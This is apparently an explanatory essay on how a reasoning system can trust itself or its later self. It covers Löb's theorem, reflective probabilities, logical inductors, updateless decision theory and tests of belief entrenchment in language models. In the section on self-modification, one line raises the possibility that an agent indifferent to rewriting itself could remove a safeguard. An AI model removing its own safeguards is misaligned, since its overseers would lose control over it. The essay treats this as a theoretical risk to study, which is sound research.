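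The theorems also don't prevent the agent from trusting its engine for reasons other than a proof. If the developers run 200 programs that the engine has cleared and none of them crashes, the agent can be highly confident that the next program the engine clears won't crash either. The theorems also don't apply directly to the fault reports of a language model, which are not theorems of a fixed formal theory.

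Löb's theorem can still apply to trust based on evidence if that trust becomes certain and exact. *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* considers a system that believes itself perfectly calibrated, and so is certain that any statement to which it gives probability 1 is true. According to the post, such a system would come to believe everything if it could also carry out the reasoning in Löb's proof. The post then asks whether a system would be safe if it were only 99% confident in itself, or if it allowed for a small error in its calibration.

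### Letting probabilities describe themselves

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to allow such a margin, which they worked on at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop. According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a language can't contain its own truth predicate but can contain its own "subjective probability" function. The draft contrasts this with an older response to Tarski that treats some statements as neither true nor false, which leaves many ordinary statements undefined along with the paradoxical ones.

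Let $P(A)$ be the probability a system gives to a statement $A$, and let $P^*$ be the symbol that the system's own language uses for this function. For every $A$ and all rational numbers $a$ and $b$, the scheme requires

$$a < P(A) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\bigl(a < P^*(A) < b\bigr) = 1.$$

If the system gives $A$ a probability of 0.7, it must be certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it doesn't have to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

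*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the forum post that announced the result, tests the scheme on $G$, a variant of the liar sentence that reads "you assign this statement a probability less than 30%".

- If $P(G)$ is above 0.3, the system is certain that it is above 0.3. It is then certain that $G$ is false, so $P(G)$ is 0, which is a contradiction.
- If $P(G)$ is below 0.3, the system is certain of that too. It is then certain that $G$ is true, so $P(G)$ is 1, which is also a contradiction.
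- If $P(G)$ is exactly 0.3, the system is certain that its probability is within any margin of 0.3, but not whether it is below 0.3. It can give probability 0.3 to being a tiny bit below and 0.7 to not being below. Since $G$ is true only if it is below, $P(G)$ is 0.3, as required.

If the system had to know the exact probability it gave $G$, it would be certain that this was 0.3 and therefore that $G$ was false. The margin prevents this, and also shows how little self-knowledge a coherent system has to give up in Caie's case, where the threshold is 0.5. There, the system gives the sentence a probability of 0.5 and is 50% confident that this probability is at least 0.5, while Caie required it to be more than 50% confident.

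### Why such probabilities exist

The scheme has to hold for all statements at once, not just the liar sentence. The argument that some assignment of probabilities achieves this uses a fixed point, as in the previous section, but here the fixed point is a whole probability function.

1. Take all the coherent probability functions for the language that give probability 1 to the axioms of some consistent background theory. This set isn't empty, any mixture of two of its members is also a member, and it is compact, a technical condition that fixed-point theorems need.
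2. For any function $p$ in the set, list every true claim of the form "$p(A)$ lies strictly between $a$ and $b$". Let $F(p)$ be the set of all functions that would be certain of these claims if $P^*$ referred to $p$. There is always at least one.
3. If $p$ changes gradually, $F(p)$ doesn't leave out any function it was approaching. This works because the inequalities are strict. If a probability lies strictly between $a$ and $b$, so do all probabilities close enough to it.
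4. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some $p$ belongs to its own $F(p)$. This $p$ is certain of every claim on the list about itself, so it satisfies the scheme.

The liar sentence has the same kind of jump, from 1 to 0, that left the developers' repair rule without a fixed point. But if $p(G)$ is exactly 0.3, the list doesn't settle which side of 0.3 $p(G)$ is on, so $F(p)$ fills the gap in the jump by including functions that give $G$ any probability from 0 to 1.

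### What approximate self-knowledge leaves out

The proof shows that a suitable function exists but doesn't say how to compute it. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges this, and adds that the result doesn't yet remove the obstacle for agents that modify themselves. (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, later gave a computable method that assigns probabilities to claims about its own probabilities.)

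The scheme also gives the system accurate beliefs about its probabilities without giving it a reason to trust them. It doesn't guarantee that the system satisfies Reflection or Total Trust about itself, since both fail for the liar sentence, as they did for the similar sentence in the previous section. The scheme doesn't cover later selves either, so a system that satisfies it may have no view on whether another hour of computing would improve its probabilities.

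*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that no coherent system satisfying the scheme can give positive probability to the claim $R$, "my probabilities are coherent and satisfy the scheme". If such a system did, a contradiction would follow from a statement $H$ that is equivalent to "my probability for $H$, given $R$, is less than 1".

1. If the system's probability for $H$ given $R$ were less than 1, the scheme would make it certain of this. It would then be certain of $H$, so its probability for $H$ given $R$ would be 1 after all. That probability must therefore be 1.
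2. The system can go through step 1 itself on the assumption that $R$ is true. Given $R$, it concludes that its probability for $H$ is 1, which means that $H$ is false. Its probability for $H$ given $R$ must therefore be 0.

The post also reports that some coherent systems are certain of their own coherence and of the scheme, but the scheme is false for them. A system can satisfy the scheme or be certain that it does, but not both.

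Accurate self-description doesn't guarantee good decisions either. One reader of the announcement described a choice between a sure $5 and a bet that pays $10 unless a liar-like statement is true. The statement has a probability of 0.1, so the bet is worth about $9. But if the system is almost certain it will take the $5, the scheme barely constrains its beliefs about what would happen if it took the bet. It could believe that the statement would then probably be true, which would make the bet worth less than $5. It would then take the $5, as it expected.

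### Why Löb's proof fails for probabilities

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. If "provable" becomes "has a probability of at least 0.95", the third fact in Löb's proof needs a margin, because a system that gives a statement a probability of exactly 0.95 can be certain only that its probability is above 0.949, or some other number below 0.95. The proof therefore establishes only "if my probability for $S$ is at least 0.951, then $A$". Step 5 fails because $S$ is now the slightly stronger statement "if my probability for $S$ is at least 0.95, then $A$".

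The probabilistic version of Löb's theorem also has a direct counterexample. A system can be certain that its probability for 0 = 1 is below 0.05. It can therefore prove "if my probability for 0 = 1 is at least 0.95, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false. If the probabilistic version held, the system would also have to prove that 0 = 1, but it doesn't. An ordinary theory can't prove the corresponding statement this way, because it would first have to prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable, which means proving its own consistency.

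Armstrong's observation removes an objection to self-trust, but as Demski and colleagues note, he didn't show that a probabilistic agent would approve its successor. They sketch some results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

### Logics that avoid the theorem

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, finds the same problem in the standard logics of knowledge and belief. If $\Box A$ means "the agent knows $A$", Löb's theorem follows from four conditions:

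- The agent can reason about statements that refer to its own knowledge.
- If it knows $A \to B$ and knows $A$, it knows $B$.
- It knows every theorem of the logic.
- If it knows $A$, it knows that it knows $A$. This is called positive introspection.

S5, the most widely used logic of knowledge, meets the last three conditions and includes the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. By the third condition, the agent knows this axiom. If the agent can also reason about self-referring statements, Löb's theorem implies that it knows every statement. KD45, the most common logic of belief, assumes that an agent's beliefs are consistent but not that they are true. That is enough to make the agent believe a contradiction, which Ahrenbach calls a crash.

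Defenders of these logics could exclude self-referring statements, but Ahrenbach replies that people reason about such statements all the time and that advanced artificial agents will too. They could also let agents "know" false things, an option Ahrenbach isn't prepared to defend. If they also keep the second and third conditions, positive introspection is the natural one to give up. Ahrenbach proposes two replacement systems, "reasonable" and "supported" Löb-safe logics.

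An AI system loses less than an ideal reasoner would by giving up positive introspection, the principle that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. Agolli distinguishes what a system contains from what its self-assessment can access, which already implies that a system may have information without knowing that it does. But an agent that often fails to know what it knows can also say less about its own reliability, so a logic without positive introspection prevents the contradiction but doesn't provide a reason for trust.

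### Estimates that remain open to revision

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess at the statement's probability. New arguments can raise or lower the guess. A proof checker, by contrast, gives no verdict unless it accepts a proof or disproof.

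Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If $x$ and $x + 2$ were prime independently of each other, about one number in 190 would begin a twin pair. Known corrections raise this by about 30%. One is that if $x$ is an odd prime, $x + 2$ is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. The same reasoning assigns probability 1 to the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes. But it would also assign probability 1 to the claim that there are infinitely many pairs of *consecutive* numbers that are both prime, until someone noticed that one of the two numbers is always even. A probability of 1 from such an estimator therefore doesn't guarantee that a claim is true.

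Heuristic estimators may allow a form of self-trust that avoids Löb's theorem. An estimator could assume by default that its own estimates are unbiased, then drop the assumption if an argument revealed a bias. The proof of Löb's theorem needs a conditional that stays proved whatever arguments come later, but a default assumption can be withdrawn.

This is still only a hope, because Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have and know of no estimator that has all six. One is that repeating an argument shouldn't change the estimate, which would rule out the double counting in the program case. They deliberately don't require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because when an estimate contains two errors that cancel out, a valid argument that corrects only one of them makes the estimate worse. Even a good estimator's estimate may therefore move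 further from the truth after it considers another valid argument.

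## Trusting a version of itself that has computed for longer

Suppose the developers give the system another hour with the same code. It will get no new evidence, but it will work out more of what the code implies, and it has to decide now whether to leave the verdict to its later self. The derivation of Reflection doesn't cover this kind of change, and Löb's theorem rules out a general proof that the later verdicts will be right. Garrabrant and colleagues designed a reasoner called a logical inductor and proved that it has a weaker kind of trust in its later self.

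Garrabrant and colleagues started from the Dutch book argument. A bookmaker who knows a logical fact that an agent doesn't can guarantee a profit. For example, someone who has factored 8,051 can charge the system 20 cents for a ticket that pays out if the number is prime, and never have to pay. Losing that bet doesn't show that the system reasoned badly with the time it had, so Garrabrant and colleagues consider only bettors with limited computing time, and count only losses that grow without limit.

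### A market in sentences

On each day $n$, the inductor gives every sentence $\phi$ a price $P_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1, which serves as its credence in $\phi$. A share in $\phi$ is worth one dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise. A slow deductive process adds proved sentences to a list. On day $n$, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

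A trader is a rule that sets how many shares to buy or sell each day, given all prices up to and including that day's. The time it takes to write down the strategy for day $n$ must be at most polynomial in $n$, and the number of shares must vary continuously with the prices.

Some sentences never reach the list, so a trader's holdings can't always be cashed in. Instead, the holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false that propositional logic allows given the list so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but can grow without limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

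Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof arrives on day $t$, the trader has never risked more than $t/2$ dollars. From then on it gains 50 cents a day, so these prices violate the criterion. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the list shows that a program crashes on input A or on input B, but not which. If "it crashes on A" is priced at 20 cents and "it crashes on B" at 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and must be worth at least $10.

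Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce prices that satisfy the criterion.

1. List all the efficient traders, give each a budget, and add them together with shrinking weights to form one large trader. If any trader on the list could exploit the prices, this one could too.
2. To set the day's prices, consider an adjustment that raises the price of whatever the large trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, without leaving the range from 0 to 1. The trades vary continuously with the prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there are prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged.
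3. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing. It can't gain, whatever is true.
4. A computer can search for prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. Its total gain then stays below $1.

### Learning faster than the proofs arrive

Suppose someone writes a new program every day. Each one finishes without crashing, but the first takes a day to run and each later one takes ten times as long as the one before. Running a program is the only way to prove that it finishes. Even so, the inductor's price on day $n$ for "program $n$ finishes without crashing" approaches 1. If that price kept dropping below 0.95, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, gain at least 5 cents and start again. It would make unlimited profits while never risking more than a dollar.

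When no efficient method can predict the individual answers, the probability a logical inductor assigns to an answer approaches how often that answer occurs. For example, the inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that some remote digit of π is a 7, if such digits are hard to predict.

The inductor also acquires some trust in its own axioms, within the limits that Gödel set. It eventually assigns high probability to the failure of any particular search for a contradiction, but it does not become certain that no contradiction exists. If the axioms are consistent, then for any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the price on day $n$ of "no contradiction has a proof of $f(n)$ symbols or fewer" approaches 1. The price of "these axioms are consistent", which puts no limit on proof length, never approaches 1 because the axioms don't settle it.

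### What an inductor knows about its own prices

The inductor's prices are computable, so arithmetic can express claims about them. Consider a sequence of sentences $\phi_n$ that a computer can write down efficiently. If $P_n(\phi_n)$ lies clearly between two bounds, the inductor assigns a probability near 1 on day $n$ to the claim that it does. If the price lies clearly outside them, that probability is near 0. As $n$ grows, the margin required by "clearly" shrinks to zero, and so does the gap between the assigned probability and 1 or 0. This resembles the scheme of Christiano and his co-authors, except that an inductor is computable and its beliefs about its own prices are accurate only in the long run.

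The margin matters for sentences like Caie's. Let $\chi_n$ be the sentence "my price on day $n$ is below 0.8". If the price were clearly below 0.8, the sentence would be true and traders would buy. If it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day $n$ approaches 0.8. They compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking you: "At ten tomorrow morning, will you assign this very claim a probability below 80%?" Confidence in the claim is a reason to doubt it, and doubt is a reason to believe it, so your credence ends up too close to 80% for you to know which side the scanner will find.

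This is consistent with the results of Oakes and Belot on forecasters that no rule can keep calibrated. Each $\chi_n$ is true if its price is below 0.8 and false otherwise, so anyone who can compare the price with 0.8 exactly can tell which. Traders can't exploit this because their trades must vary continuously with the price. Foster and Vohra protected a forecaster by using randomization to hide its exact forecast, while logical induction limits how precisely a bettor can react to the price.

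### The self-trust theorem

Now let $f(n)$ be some day after $n$, as far ahead as one likes, provided that a trader can recognise the day efficiently when it comes. Write $\mathbb{E}_n$ for the inductor's estimates on day $n$. In the long run, the inductor expects no net change in its credence:

$$P_n(\phi_n) \approx \mathbb{E}_n\bigl(P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\bigr),$$

where the difference between the two sides goes to zero as $n$ grows. This is the martingale property for a reasoner that gains no outside evidence and only computes for longer.

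A simple trade shows why. Suppose that $\phi_n$ keeps costing 40 cents when the inductor's estimate of its later price is 60 cents. A trader buys a share for 40 cents and, for 60 cents, sells a promise to pay the share's price on day $f(n)$. The trader can build this promise from shares in sentences such as "the later price is above 0.37". On day $f(n)$, the trader sells the share for the amount the trader owes and keeps the 20 cents.

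Lack of drift is weak evidence of reliability, since the anti-expert from earlier had none either. But the same kind of trade can depend on what the later prices turn out to be. Let $X_n$ be a quantity between 0 and 1, and let $w$ be a weight between 0 and 1 that varies continuously with the prices on day $f(n)$. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X_n \cdot w) \approx \mathbb{E}_n\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}(X_n) \cdot w\bigr).$$

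Self-trust follows if $w$ picks out the cases where the later self is confident. For a threshold $p$ and a small width $\delta$, let $w$ be 0 if the later price of $\phi_n$ is at most $p$, rise in a straight line as the price goes from $p$ to $p + \delta$, and be 1 above that. If $p$ is 0.7 and $\delta$ is 0.02, a later price of 0.705 gets a weight of 0.25. Writing $\mathbb{1}(\phi_n)$ for the quantity that is 1 if $\phi_n$ is true and 0 if it is false, Theorem 4.12.4 of *Logical Induction* is

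$$\mathbb{E}_n\bigl(\mathbb{1}(\phi_n) \cdot w\bigr) \gtrsim p \cdot \mathbb{E}_n(w),$$

where $\gtrsim$ means that any shortfall on the left goes to zero as $n$ grows. The weight is positive only when the later price is above $p$, so the later price times $w$ is always at least $p$ times $w$. The inductor's estimates come to respect this inequality, and the previous result then lets $\mathbb{1}(\phi_n)$ take the place of the later price.

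Dividing by $\mathbb{E}_n(w)$ gives a bound on a conditional credence. Given that its later credence in a sentence will be above 0.95, the inductor's present credence in that sentence should be at least about 0.95, even if it currently assigns the sentence a low probability. This follows only if $\mathbb{E}_n(w)$ doesn't shrink towards zero. If the inductor assigns a probability of 0.001 to becoming that confident, and its estimates are still off by 0.002, the theorem puts no useful limit on the conditional credence.

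### Why the threshold has to be soft

Let $\phi_n$ be the sentence "my price for this sentence on day $f(n)$ is below 0.5". The price on day $f(n)$ will be extremely close to 0.5, and today the inductor gives about even odds that it will be below 0.5.

The theorem would be false with a sharp threshold at 0.5. $\phi_n$ is false whenever the later price is at least 0.5, so the left-hand side would be 0. The right-hand side would be 0.5 times the probability that the later price is at least 0.5, or about 0.25.

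The soft threshold avoids this because it gives almost no weight to a later price barely above 0.5, which leaves both sides near 0. If the threshold is 0.49 and $\delta$ is well under 0.01, the later price gets full weight whichever side of 0.5 it falls on. The left-hand side is then about 0.5 and the right-hand side is 0.49, as the theorem requires. At a threshold of 0.51, both sides are 0.

The inductor can therefore trust its later self in general and still expect to outperform it on a paradoxical sentence $\phi_n$. Its credence in $\phi_n$ should be very low if it conditions on its later price being exactly 0.5, but roughly 0.5 if it conditions only on that price being extremely close to 0.5.

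### How this compares with Total Trust

Theorem 4.12.4 has the same one-sided form as Total Trust, with the later self as the expert. The theorem is about sentences, but the argument for it also works for estimates of any quantity between 0 and 1, which Total Trust covers too.

Total Trust fails outright for the sentence about the later price, but the condition with a soft threshold holds for it. The softened condition holds only approximately, in the long run, and for sequences that a computer can write down efficiently. Dorst and his co-authors assumed finitely many possibilities and got an exact condition.

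An inductor also satisfies something closer to Reflection. If $w$ picks out a narrow window around 0.7 instead of all prices above 0.7, the inductor's credence given a later price in that window should be about 0.7. As discussed earlier, Reflection fails for experts who doubt that they are the expert. The inductor's later self has almost no such doubt, because in the long run its beliefs about its own prices are almost exactly right.

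The inductor can also delegate a choice to its later self, provided that the choice varies continuously with the later self's estimates. Suppose the later self divides a stake between two options, $X$ and $Y$. It puts everything on $Y$ if it estimates that $Y$ is at least as good, everything on $X$ if it estimates that $X$ is better by $\delta$ or more, and shifts the stake smoothly from $Y$ to $X$ as the estimated advantage of $X$ rises from 0 to $\delta$. The result for weighted estimates then implies that today's inductor expects this rule to do at least as well as always taking $Y$, and at most $\delta$ worse than always taking $X$, apart from an error that vanishes in the long run. A later self with a sharp cutoff, which bought $\phi_n$ for 50 cents whenever its price was at least 0.5, would lose every time it bought, whereas under the continuous rule it would buy almost nothing.

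### How little the theorem guarantees on any given day

All of these results concern what happens as $n$ grows without limit, and no general method can compute how long convergence takes. Suppose a computer could find, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. It could then decide whether a given sentence $\phi$ is provable by searching at once for a proof of $\phi$ and for a day on which the price of $\phi$ is too low for a theorem. One search must succeed, because the price of $\phi$ settles below 1 if $\phi$ isn't provable. No computer can decide provability for a theory with enough arithmetic, so no computer can find such a day for every theorem and margin.

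The criterion also permits terrible beliefs on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would still be one if all its prices on day 23 were set to zero. An assessor who knows only that a reasoner satisfies the criterion therefore can't tell whether today's credences are sensible, or whether tomorrow's will be better.

"Logical Induction" states that logical inductors are not for practical use. The algorithm finds its prices by brute force, and nobody can direct it to spend its time on one question, whereas the system in the program case will spend its hour on a particular piece of code. A deployed language model also stops after a finite amount of reasoning, so a guarantee about the limit may never become relevant to it. The theory does establish that a computable reasoner can trust its later self in this way without running into Löb's theorem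 or the liar sentence.

### Agents with no reason to rewrite their choices

An agent may trust its later beliefs and still want to change its later decisions. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying on heads is worth $45 on average. Once the agent learns that the coin landed heads and updates on that, it expects paying only to lose it $10, so it refuses. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would make itself pay on heads.

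Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. Such an agent pays on heads without rewriting itself. Demski and colleagues ask when, in general, such an agent has no incentive to change its own choices. In their model, a policy assigns an action to each observation. A self-modifying action forces the agent's response to some other observation. Each such action has a harmless lookalike, such as a robot only pretending to rewire itself with a soldering iron.

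Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. Its only assumption is policy fairness, which means that a policy's expected value depends only on outward behaviour. Any policy in which the agent rewrites itself then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without rewriting. They find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so no decision-maker has to trust another.

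A more realistic agent chooses each action separately, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is more than two-thirds confident that its other choice will be red, it should press red, although it would earn more if it could force both choices to be green.

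The theorem for this agent can simply assume such traps away, by requiring that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own overall, the agent judges each of its actions at least as good too. Demski and colleagues call this "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent then trusts its decisions only because the theorem assumes it thinks they are good. Their main theorem replaces it with five narrower assumptions:

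- **Limited self-modification:** each rewriting action changes the response to one other observation, and can't install a further rewriting action.
- **Fine-grained fairness:** rewriting a response is worth exactly as much as taking the lookalike action when the response would have been the same anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax:** the agent expects "whichever response is best" to be worth at least as much as the particular response that is best.
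- **Action coordination:** the agent is certain that the response its rule would pick on its own is also the one that fits best with its best ordinary action now.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure:** the agent is certain that it will follow its rule, though it needn't know what the rule will recommend.

Suppose the system could bind itself today to report "fault" if tomorrow's log shows a crash. There is an argument that it has no reason to do this.

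1. By fine-grained fairness, forcing the report is worth the same as taking the lookalike action today, given that tomorrow's report will be "fault" anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action today and a report tomorrow.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the best combination is worth no more than the best ordinary action today, given that tomorrow's report will be whichever one belongs to the best combination.
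4. By action coordination, that report is the one the system's rule will pick.
5. The system already knows that it will follow its rule, so this condition adds nothing. Forcing the report is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action.

The weak point is step 3. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Suppose that, with today's action held fixed, a report of "fault" is worth 8 to the system and "no fault" is worth 5. The assumption requires the system to value "whichever report is best" at 8 or more. But if it hasn't finished the comparison and sees a one-in-three chance that "no fault" will win, it might value that at 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 5 = 7. It would then prefer to force a report of "fault". The theorem requires the system to know how good its later choice will be, even if it can't predict the choice. That is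 nearly as demanding as requiring it to predict the choice.

The conclusion is only that the agent never *strictly* prefers to rewrite itself. It may still be indifferent between rewriting itself and not, and an indifferent agent could remove a safeguard.

### Combining the two approaches

Logical induction looks like the natural way to repair step 3, since it describes reasoners that haven't finished their calculations. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited result of this kind. It also explains that an older tool, the reflective oracle, isn't enough because it lets an agent look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own, which no real machine can do.

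An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and an inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that committed itself on day 1 might be bound by nonsense. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it learns later unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a variant of the coin game in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them, and pay if its probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay.

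It isn't clear how to carry this over to a reasoner that learns by computing, because it has no list of possible observations to plan for. One could treat its entire set of beliefs as the observation, but a sentence listing all of today's credences is far longer than any sentence the inductor gives a credence to today. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that extends its credences to such sentences, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and a few further conditions would lead to a more realistic theorem.

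### When one inductor should trust another

Demski has since given these questions of decision theory a lower priority. *Abram Demski*, a profile from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes a project about agents that update in the ordinary way. The project uses two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI, to study when the first should trust the second.

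In 2026 Demski and Anson Berns worked on extending two things to this setting, the theory of Total Trust and the later results of Herrmann and his co-authors on delegating to an AI system. Demski focused on how to build an AI that would deserve trust, and Berns on showing which proposals fail. AI models did much of the mathematics and wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This check guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement matches its English description, and Demski and Berns found several large mismatches.

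The main reason for trust no longer applies when the human and the AI are separate inductors. The argument for no expected net change relies on a trader who buys a share today and sells it later at the later price. A trader in the human market can't sell at the AI's prices, so nothing forces the human inductor's estimates to match them. Trust has to come from the AI's record, from which the human inductor can learn how far to correct the AI's stated probabilities.

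This works only if the answers arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's average error goes to zero on a series of questions if it can check the earlier answers before judging the next question. If the axioms never settle a question, the criterion keeps the price from converging to 0 or 1 but doesn't fix it in between, so two inductors can disagree forever. Demski hopes to apply the model to moral questions, on which people are unsure of their own feedback, but many of those questions may never be settled either.

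Demski acknowledges several gaps in the model. It covers what an AI should be trained to do, but not whether training would produce an AI that does it. Its decision theory is naive, because it leaves out updateless reasoning and the agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave a smaller sum in an open one. The model also leaves out self-fulfilling forecasts, such as a prediction of a bank run that helps cause one.

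## Testing a language model for predictable changes of belief

An ideal Bayesian doesn't expect its credences to move in a particular direction, and neither does a logical inductor in the long run. A language model may be neither, so an assessor has to test whether its credences change predictably.

1. Ask the model for its credence in each of several hundred claims, such as "this program has a fault".
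2. Let it reason about each claim, or show it its own earlier answers.
3. Ask for its credence again.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts the change in credence from the starting credence.

If $b$ is the starting credence and $\Delta b$ the change, the slope of the line is

$$M = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta b,\, b)}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}.$$

The martingale property requires the average change to be zero at every starting credence, so the slope should be zero too.

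Suppose half the claims start at 0.7 and half at 0.3, and after reasoning the averages are 0.76 and 0.24. The average change is +0.06 for the first group and −0.06 for the second. These changes differ by 0.12 and the starting credences differ by 0.4, so the slope is 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.3. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, call a positive slope belief entrenchment, because the model tends to move further towards the side it already favored. A negative slope means the model tends to move away from that side, which researchers usually interpret as overreaction to new information.

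The assessor should check the average change as well as the slope. If the model moved 0.05 towards "fault" on every program, the slope would be zero but the change would still be predictable.

Adding text to a model's context can also change its confidence, even when the text is irrelevant to the question. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave two older models science questions with unrelated passages. GPT-4o's average stated confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.86, and GPT-3.5's from 0.85 to 0.71. An assessor therefore needs a control condition in which the model reads irrelevant text of similar length before answering again.

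### Which of the two credences is wrong

A positive slope can occur whether reasoning improved the model's calibration or worsened it. In the example above, if 76% of the claims that started at 0.7 are true and 24% of those that started at 0.3 are true, the model was underconfident at first and reasoning corrected this. If the figures are 70% and 30% instead, the model was well calibrated at first and reasoning made it overconfident. The slope is 0.3 in both cases, so the assessor needs to know which claims are true to tell which happened.

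Even a perfect Bayesian can have a positive slope. The martingale property concerns the changes an agent expects, whereas the regression uses the changes that happen. A Bayesian that starts out too cautious will see evidence for the side it already favored more often than it expected.

### A model that never changes its mind

A model whose second credence always equals its first has a slope of zero and passes the test, even if it ignored everything it read. To detect this, an assessor can add decisive evidence, such as a crash that anyone can reproduce, to some of the questions and check that the model's credence changes.

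Passing also doesn't show that the model's later credences deserve trust. The overreacting system described earlier, which moves from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1 when it should move to 0.7 or 0.3, has no drift. The assessor can test whether the earlier self should defer to the later one by taking claims with the same starting credence and checking how many are true at each final credence. Reflection is appropriate if about 90% of the claims that end at 0.9 are true, and similarly for every other value. Total Trust about these claims requires only that at least 90% of those that end at 0.9 or higher are true, that at most 10% of those that end at 0.1 or lower are true, and so on for other thresholds. The overreacting system fails both checks because only 70% of its claims at 0.9 are true.

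### Noise in the first reading

Any single reading of a model's credence contains error. Suppose the model's credence is 0.7 but the first reading is 0.8. The next reading will probably be closer to 0.7, so the credence will seem to have fallen. Errors like this lower the slope, because an error that raises the first reading also reduces the apparent change.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out the size of this bias. If $\beta$ is the model's real credence and the errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the measured slope approaches

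$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta\beta,\, \beta) - \sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\beta) + \sigma^2}.$$

In the example with starts of 0.7 and 0.3, the real credences have a variance of 0.04. If readings are typically off by 0.1, $\sigma^2$ is 0.01. A model with no drift would have a measured slope of −0.01/0.05 = −0.2 and would seem to overreact. The entrenched model, whose real slope is 0.3, would have a measured slope of only 0.002/0.05 = 0.04.

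The assessor can remove the bias by reading the starting credence twice, using one reading $b$ to calculate the change and the other, $b'$, to predict it:

$$\tilde M = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta b,\, b')}{\mathrm{Cov}(b,\, b')}.$$

The error in $b'$ is independent of the errors in $b$ and $\Delta b$, so it averages out, and the entrenched model's slope is again 0.012/0.04 = 0.3. Akke and colleagues used the model's credence from the previous round as the second reading. They tested this on a simulated agent that updated perfectly but whose credences they could read only with noise. Its slope was −0.035 without the correction and 0.002 with it. The method depends on the errors being independent, so it doesn't help if both readings are wrong in the same way.

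### Reasoning without new evidence

He and colleagues ran the regression on six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Llama 4. The models forecast real events, judged contested opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and predicted whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper, given its abstract and reviews. They reasoned step by step in some runs and debated copies of themselves in others. The model was encouraged to doubt its first opinion, told to argue only for that opinion, or given neither instruction.

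With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. The three exceptions were all paper predictions with instructions to argue for the model's first opinion. The average slope for a single step of reasoning was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. If the drift is zero at a credence of 0.5, a forecast of 0.9 would rise by about 0.015 per step, which could add up over a long chain. Telling models to question themselves barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none. Debate worked better for forecasts, where 12 of 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

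The credences in this study came from a judge, usually GPT-4o, which read each step and estimated the probability that the answer was yes. Its estimates correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who rated small samples. But the judge's instructions were to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the slopes may partly reflect how persuasive it found the reasoning. Random errors by the judge probably don't explain the positive slopes, since they would normally lower the slope.

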